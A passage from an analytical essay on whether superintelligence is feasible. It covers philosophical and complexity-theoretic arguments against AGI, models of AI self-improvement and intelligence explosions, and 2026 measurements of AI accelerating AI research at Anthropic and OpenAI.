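Even when the distribution changes, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean a learner will fail. Some of what it has learned may still hold in the new conditions, just as the rules of addition hold for numbers nobody has added before. People often cope with unfamiliar situations, and Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence partly by this ability to respond adequately "without any preparation". That phrase seems too strong, because evolution shaped human brains over a very long time and children spend years learning. If past experience can prepare a brain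 for situations unlike any it has met, we need a further reason to think it could never prepare a program.

### Simulating a brain

One possible reason superintelligence cannot be built is that brains do something no program can do. Chalmers denies this in his emulation argument, where he assumes that people could simulate a brain as they simulate other physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith consider a strong form of this assumption, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealized computer, can calculate anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a version about physics, on which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any physical system that can exist with finite resources. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine could not do this for quantum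 systems, and proposed a universal quantum computer that could.

If the principle is true and the brain is such a system, a computer could in theory simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, it only covers what a computer could do once someone had supplied the equations and the initial state. For a brain, someone would have to specify the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

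The last answer is the weakest. A living person is also one history of a non-ergodic system and can't predict an open environment either. An emulated brain that coped with the world as well as its original would be a human-level AI, even if it didn't act exactly as the original would have.

The objection about missing data is much stronger, at least against a perfect simulation. Nobody will ever measure 10<sup>26</sup> particles in a living brain. But an emulation may not need that much detail. The particles in a brain move constantly and are arranged differently in every person, yet people remain intelligent. Their exact state might determine what someone says next without determining whether that person can think. If describing each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses were enough, an emulation would need to specify at least a hundred billion times fewer items. That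 would still be a huge task, and nobody knows whether describing the synapses would be enough.

Defenders of neural networks sometimes argue instead from the universal approximation theorem. It shows that a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if it has enough units and they apply a suitable nonlinear function. If intelligent behavior were such a function, some network could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show whether training would find that network, and that it covers only fixed functions on fixed ranges, while people keep encountering new kinds of input. They are right about both limits. The theorem removes one possible obstacle, a lack of capacity in the networks, but does not show whether networks can learn what they would need.

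### Rapaport's reply

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks the book shows a much weaker claim than impossibility. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". The "epistemic" sense is that no known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "logical" sense is that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the logical sense, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the epistemic one. They write, for instance, that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

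Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing supposed that such a program existed and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof for complex systems. They say instead that a solution would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled one out. Rapaport answers that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

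Rapaport also questions how good a model would have to be. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines to miss puns and respond badly to emergencies, but people do both. Drawing on the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, Rapaport argues that every useful model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to take in everything could not act. So an AI might need partial models for the same reason that people do.

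Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument assumes an emulation of intelligence must be perfect. They say people have no idea how even a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met, and so cannot emulate that ability at any level of exactness. This is a fair correction, but it leaves them with a harder claim to defend. Partial models of complex systems exist, as they acknowledge, so they would have to show that all such models, including those a computer learns from data without anyone writing down the equations, must fall short of what intelligence requires. They say learned models will fall short too, but their main reason is the argument about changing distributions, which shows only that success is not guaranteed.

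### Whether a machine must model people to surpass them

According to Landgrebe and Smith's book, the only way to engineer intelligence comparable to ours is to emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport sees no reason to accept this. He distinguishes emulating someone's behavior, which means following the same procedure in detail, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) suggests that even if no computer could have the human kind of intelligence, computers might have another kind that comes close to it.

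Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably set aside chess and Go programs, which surpass people without modelling them, because a board game has fixed rules and a fixed set of positions, which makes it a logic system. Weather forecasting is a better test. The atmosphere is turbulent, forecasters' models leave out most of what happens in it, and detailed forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. These forecasts are still far better than anything a person could produce by looking at the sky, and the programs that make them contain no model of a human forecaster. A machine can therefore outdo people at predicting a complex system without a full model of the system or any model of the people.

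Some tasks, such as teaching, negotiating and governing, do require a model of people. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be far better than us at nearly all of these. But a good negotiator relies on a rough and often mistaken idea of what the other side wants. A machine would have to improve on that idea, which is a much lower standard than emulating a brain.

The part of Landgrebe and Smith's case that survives is about generality. Experts spent decades modeling the weather, a problem they had already defined. Nobody will do the same for every situation a person might meet, so a general intelligence would have to form adequate models of unfamiliar situations by itself. Whether trained systems can do this is an open question about those systems, and a theorem about averages can't settle it.

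### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues more narrowly that nobody could in practice find a program with human abilities by machine learning, because the search is intractable. It accepts that human thinking may be a form of computation, and so that such a program is possible in principle.

A problem is tractable, in the usual technical sense, if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Intractable problems soon become impractical to solve as they get larger, much as trying every combination becomes impractical in Bostrom's example of searching for longer proofs.

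To isolate the difficulty of the search itself, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples of human behavior as she has time for, free of errors and bias, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

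Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n)

- *s* is a situation, described in at most *n* bits.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| is the program's chance of getting it right by picking a behavior at random.
- ε(*n*) is how much better than random it has to be. This margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

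The standard is extremely low. Suppose that there are 1,000 possible behaviors, ten of which a person might show, so that random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If situations take *n* = 10,000 bits to describe and the required margin over chance is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, a program that succeeds 1.000001% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia's probability of finding such a program may also shrink in the same way as the margin.

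The proof that she will fail uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has access to samples from a distribution, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. They are also promised that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program, no longer than a given limit, predicts every label correctly, or no program within that limit does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

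Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that such a learning method exists.
2. Give it samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program that does best.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because in the other case no program within the limit could do so. If it doesn't, then very probably no perfect program exists, because the learning method would have found something better than chance.

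If the learning method were tractable, every step would be too, and so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no tractable learning method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. Like most results of its kind, it depends on an unproven but widely believed assumption, closely related to P ≠ NP, that certain problems have no efficient solution.

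They conclude from it that real engineers, who have worse data than Dr. Ingenia, must face a problem at least as hard. They also conclude that any AI system that appears in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people in casual use but will not approximate human behavior when someone tests it rigorously. Building the mind one ability at a time would not help, they argue, because engineers who could tractably make the parts and put them together would have a tractable method for the whole. A 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, restates the argument that AI systems cannot realistically have people's general abilities, because developers make them in months or years, not eons.

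### Guerzhoy's objection

If the proof worked, it would also rule out machine learning that already succeeds. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy observes that one could replace human behavior throughout the proof with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing any of the mathematics. Learning to classify those photographs would then be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would imply that learning to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is intractable, though that task is trivial.

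Guerzhoy traces the mistake to the distribution that the examples come from. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behavior, but their proof allows any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that learns from human behavior. The reduction applies her method to samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may look nothing like human behavior, and depends on the method still working. So the theorem shows that no tractable method can learn from every distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Computer scientists have known for decades that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

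A hard problem can have many easy instances. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. But if each condition involves only two variables, an ordinary computer can solve the problem quickly. To show that learning human behavior is intractable, someone would have to prove that human behavior is one of the hard cases.

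Human behavior may be easier to learn than arbitrary data because it has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. Learning methods also have inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design well suited to photographs. A different design might suit human behavior, and no theorem about arbitrary data can rule this out.

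This also undermines the claim that real engineers have a harder problem than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by requiring a method that works on any distribution. The difficulty of her task is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineers' task.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding human behavior that is hard to learn. They mention that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, and some computations scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. Learning might be much easier if the data included the written intermediate steps, and the problem might become unnatural if it left them out. For example, no learner could predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random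 key, but neither could another person. The repair would have to identify behavior that is hard to learn and also matters for intelligence.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper, and van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The objection doesn't show that machine learning can produce AGI, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. It leaves open how hard it is to learn human behavior.

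Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also argues from evolution that if no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human language, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident, unless P = NP. This is less persuasive than the objection to the proof. Evolution did not collect samples of human behavior and fit a program to them, so its success doesn't show that Dr. Ingenia's method would succeed. There is also a selection effect, as with Chalmers's argument from evolution, because even if our existence were such an accident, anyone who wonders about the odds must live where it happened.

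Even a repaired theorem might have little to do with superintelligence, because AI-by-Learning measures how closely a program resembles people. AlphaZero learned Go without any human games, and a winning move could count against it on this measure if no person would play it. Superintelligence requires only performance, though van Rooij and colleagues write of "human-like or -level" AI as if the two went together. The theorem would matter more if a program had to imitate people before it could surpass them.

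### The argument from Gödel

An older argument, from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, starts from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, we can construct a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no such system can capture everything that human mathematicians can do. Penrose does not conclude that the mind is beyond science. As Guerzhoy explains, he allows that thinking may be a kind of computation that no Turing machine can perform. The standard answer to the argument is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To know that the sentence is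 true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. But a system that completely described the mathematician's own reasoning would be enormously complicated, and people have no reliable way to tell that their reasoning is free of contradictions, and often find that it isn't.

### What each argument still has to establish

Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no partial model, whether written by people or learned by a computer, could let a machine deal with unfamiliar situations as well as people do. That is hard to prove, but it has testable consequences. They predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep renewing with material absent from the training data. They acknowledge that failures on particular tests would not prove their thesis. Repeated success, however, would count heavily against it.

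Van Rooij and colleagues would need a precise definition of human-like behavior and a proof that no tractable method can learn its distribution. To rule out superintelligence, they would also have to show that a machine must learn to behave like people before it can outperform them. The Lucas-Penrose argument needs the premise that mathematicians can know that their own reasoning is consistent, and this premise seems the least promising of all.

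## Whether AI that improves AI would speed up or slow down

If machines can learn to do AI research as well as people, they will change its pace. Each improvement might make the next one easier, in which case human-level AI could lead to superintelligence within a few years or even months. Or each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so that progress takes decades or stops before reaching superintelligence.

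### Good and Chalmers on the explosion

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. But the improvements can continue forever and still add up to a small gain. Suppose the first new machine is 10% more capable than its designer, the next improves on that by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, ability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

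Chalmers ruled this out with the premise that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion, which he called the proportionality thesis. A 10% gain then leads to another 10% gain, and after 50 generations the machines are 117 times as capable as at the start. Chalmers thought the gains might well grow, because a 10% increase in ability could lead to breakthroughs that raise ability by much more than 10%. As evidence, he argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

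The premise is about the size of each step, not how long it takes. Fifty generations would take about two years if each took two weeks, and fifty years if each took a year.

### Thorstad's objections

The most thorough philosophical criticism comes from Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. At a steady 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Thorstad thinks such an unusual prediction needs very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

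Good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher. He allows that they might escape one of its causes, the growing time people need to learn what their predecessors discovered.

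Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's time can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Making those steps a hundred times as fast already speeds up the whole by a factor of 9.2, so speeding them up further adds little. Hardware progress also faces physical and financial limits, since the best chips have transistors only about ten atoms across and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

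Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modeling, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he doubts that anyone can make sense of this claim.

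He also finds the positive arguments weak. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that greater intelligence makes someone better at design. Bostrom's fastest model assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it gets better. Bostrom supported this by supposing that past progress in computing came from a roughly constant research effort, which is hard to reconcile with the 18-fold rise in chip research.

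Accelerating growth can also stop accelerating. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to past population growth and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026.

### How defenders can reply

The argument about performance depends heavily on the choice of scale. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 40 points a year for 30 years improves linearly by rating, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent improve a thousandfold. Neither scale is obviously the right one. This weakens Thorstad's claim that performance has grown only linearly, but it doesn't show that intelligence has grown exponentially.

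Ord's arithmetic about bottlenecks also allows for a lot of acceleration. A tenfold speedup would be small for an intelligence explosion, but he observes that it would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year. That could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated again.

Defenders of the intelligence explosion accept that ideas get harder to find, and several of their models include these diminishing returns. They argue that an explosion is still possible because AI progress also increases the number of researchers. Whether it is likely depends on whether the added researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

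### The standard equation

Most models of self-improvement start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

*A* measures how capable the AI is, and the left side is how fast *A* is growing. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how much existing ability helps with further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the rate.

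With *k* = 1 and a starting ability of 1, the solutions are (1 + *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> for *r* = 0.5, *e<sup>t</sup>* for *r* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/2)<sup>2</sup> for *r* = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

At time 1, the fastest of the three curves is less than twice as high as the slowest. By time 1.8, it is 28 times as high. Anyone who measured progress only in the first half of this period would find it hard to tell which curve they were on, especially with noisy data.

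Hardly anyone who uses these models thinks real ability could become infinite. The infinite value, which mathematicians call a singularity, shows that the equation must stop being accurate before then, though it could still describe much of the rise well.

### Ideas against researchers

To find out what *r* might be, Ord sets out a derivation that several economists have used. It begins with a 1995 model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

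dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

- *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is how productive each researcher is.
- λ is at most 1. It allows for the fact that researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β is greater than 0. It represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is 1, then each time *A* doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

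With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let *A* be its computational efficiency, meaning how much research labor it provides per unit of computing power. If *C* is the computing power available, then *L* = *CA*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

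dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If *C* is constant, so is δC<sup>λ</sup>, and this is the standard equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β.

Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.25, *r* is 1.5 and the growth rate rises by 41% with each doubling. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, *r* is 0.5 and the growth rate falls by 29% with each doubling. Diminishing returns hold back growth in both cases, but they prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the gain from the larger workforce.

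The model has no separate role for experiments, which also use computing power and may limit the pace of research however many AI researchers there are. It also covers gains in efficiency, not intelligence, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. That seems right only if the model's other assumptions hold, most importantly that AI can already do the whole job of AI research.

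### Growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Replace *A<sup>r</sup>* with any function *f*(*A*), and the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to ∞

A singularity occurs only if this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = *A*<sup>1.5</sup>, starting from 1, it equals 2, the time at which the last column of the table ends. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the integral is infinite, so ability is finite at every moment, though it still grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Growth like this could happen if the number of AI researchers grew with *A*, and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm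 of their number because they learned from one another.

Functions like this are unusual, so the first correction would matter little by itself. Ord's other correction matters more. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with its successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. The standard equation leaves it out and treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. So there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are.

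The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. This happens in an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the researchers are themselves AIs. They take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

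Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first five doublings are complete after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years, so after four years computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. The limit removes the singularity, but growth is still fast, with speed increasing 16-fold every year from then on.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can improve the software around it in seconds, but that is a small part of AI research, and the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else changed. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI took over more of the research, then settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off.

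This answers part of Thorstad's criticism by giving up the most extreme predictions. It also makes the generation time worth measuring, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report it.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Laboratories can speed up AI progress by buying more chips or hiring more people, without any feedback from AI at all. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number that separates the two, similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

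R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, safety checks and other delays, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains lead to larger ones in later generations if *R* is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. If *a* = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, then *R* is 0.75. If better testing raised χ to 0.8, *R* would be 1.2. In the equation Ord uses, *R* is λ/β, so it is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

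Extra spending multiplies the pace of progress in this model but leaves *R* unchanged. Progress can therefore be very fast when *R* is below 1, and a process with *R* just above 1 can look ordinary at first. Burtsev finds that improvements passing between laboratories can push the whole industry above the threshold even if each laboratory alone is below it. And because σ can rise, a period of self-amplification may end without intervention. It is therefore hard to tell from a rising line on a graph whether an explosion has begun.

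### What the laboratories have measured

The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and examined the company's internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was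 1.4. One possible reason for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep.

The evaluators guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. That fits *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

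Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic was also more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

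OpenAI has mostly published a different kind of evidence. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, covers how much its researchers use AI agents, how they spend their time, and how much code and how many experiments they produce. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents, working without help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

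A task success rate can double without doubling the pace of progress. In a September post with the same main title, OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Conversely, a laboratory whose progress stayed steady could still be relying heavily on AI. This would happen if AI assistance were just enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, and AI could then be responsible for a large part of each gain.

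The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are not directly comparable. METR compared one company's recent scores with its earlier ones, so a different starting period or index would give a different result. OpenAI's success rate measures what agents can do on individual tasks, which is closer to an input to progress than to progress itself. The companies may also have different bottlenecks.

Counting code is especially misleading. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa lists reasons why a large increase in code may mean a much smaller increase in research. AI systems may write twice as much code to do the same thing. They may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor programs that nobody would otherwise have written, which are worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Kwa still thinks Anthropic's researchers may have become more than twice as productive, while the company's research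 as a whole gained less because it also depends on computing power. Others at METR disagree with his model. Asking researchers directly has a similar problem. In a May survey of how people use AI, METR warned that reported gains in speed probably overstate gains in value.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a small experiment in which he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. The system did so from that single instruction, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the one that built it. The experiment shows that AI can carry out many of the steps of training a model by itself, but it gives little evidence that AI could find the ideas needed for a better successor.

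### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen drew some version of this distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Two thought the real difficulty would be recognizing good ideas, since AI can already produce a great many. One researcher at a leading company said that once a model can reliably judge its own answers, progress no longer has to wait for people to do it.

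Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints, so at least 11 held both of these views. As possible limits, 11 of the 25 mentioned computing power and five mentioned data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies have watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections fail. But neither group's opinion is neutral. The companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have investors to impress. Several participants said that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation in universities.

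The sample was also far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them through papers on self-improvement, and asked participants to recommend others. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before the period in which Anthropic's progress appears to have doubled, so some participants might well answer differently now.

### What the measurements imply about r

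Calculating *r* from the figures for Anthropic may be misleading. In the standard equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>r−1</sup>. If the growth rate doubled while *A* increased tenfold, then 10<sup>r−1</sup> = 2, and *r* is about 1.3, which would be enough for an explosion.

The calculation needs two assumptions that nobody can yet justify. The first is that a benchmark index measures the same thing as *A*. This matters because the value of *r* depends on the scale. If *A* grows exponentially, *r* is 1, but the logarithm of *A* grows in a straight line, so its *r* is 0. The second assumption is that *k* stayed the same. When a company first gives its researchers a useful AI assistant, they may all start working twice as fast, which doubles *k*. Growth would then be twice as fast but would not keep accelerating, even though AI had caused the whole increase. A single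 doubling of the growth rate fits a one-time rise in *k* and continuing acceleration equally well.

Better evidence would be a growth rate that kept rising after researchers had fully adopted the tools, and rose faster than spending on chips and staff could explain. But Ord proves that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an eventual singularity, because a singularity depends on how returns behave at every higher level of ability. Thorstad made the same point informally when criticizing Turing.

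Current evidence suggests that AI is noticeably speeding up AI research in at least one laboratory, which is more than Thorstad's arguments would have led most readers to expect by 2026. The evidence doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. The evaluators found a much smaller acceleration when they included all developers' models, which is a reason not to assume that it is.

### Superintelligence without an explosion

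Superintelligence doesn't require *r* to be above 1. In the earlier example with *k* = 1, a hundredfold increase takes 1.8 units of time if *r* is 1.5, 4.6 units if *r* is 1, and 18 units if *r* is 0.5. The delay becomes prohibitive only when *r* is very low. At *r* = −1, the same increase would take about 5,000 units. The equation assumes no upper limit on ability, so a real limit could stop growth early in any of these cases, including the explosive one (*r* = 1.5).

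Computing power is also unlikely to stay constant, although the calculation of *r* assumed it would. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips make slower and slower progress. If the supply instead grows exponentially, the extra researchers it supports can make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With these values, efficiency eventually grows at the same percentage rate as the supply of chips. This would be steady exponential growth without an explosion, for as long as people kept paying for more chips.

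An explosion might also fail to produce superintelligence. Ord points out that some measures of AI could rise sharply while important abilities lagged behind. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Even unlimited computing power might not make such a system good at work that nobody knows how to score automatically. The system could become vastly more efficient at AI research, as measured by tests, and still fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

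## What the abilities of current systems show

In 2026 AI systems settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for generations. Yet the best systems still do worse than a competent employee on many ordinary tasks. Anyone judging whether superintelligence is feasible from current abilities has to account for both facts.

### New theorems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence, because people can check a proof whatever they think of the system that produced it. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Better arrangements exist, but Erdős conjectured that even in the best ones, the number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.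 Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

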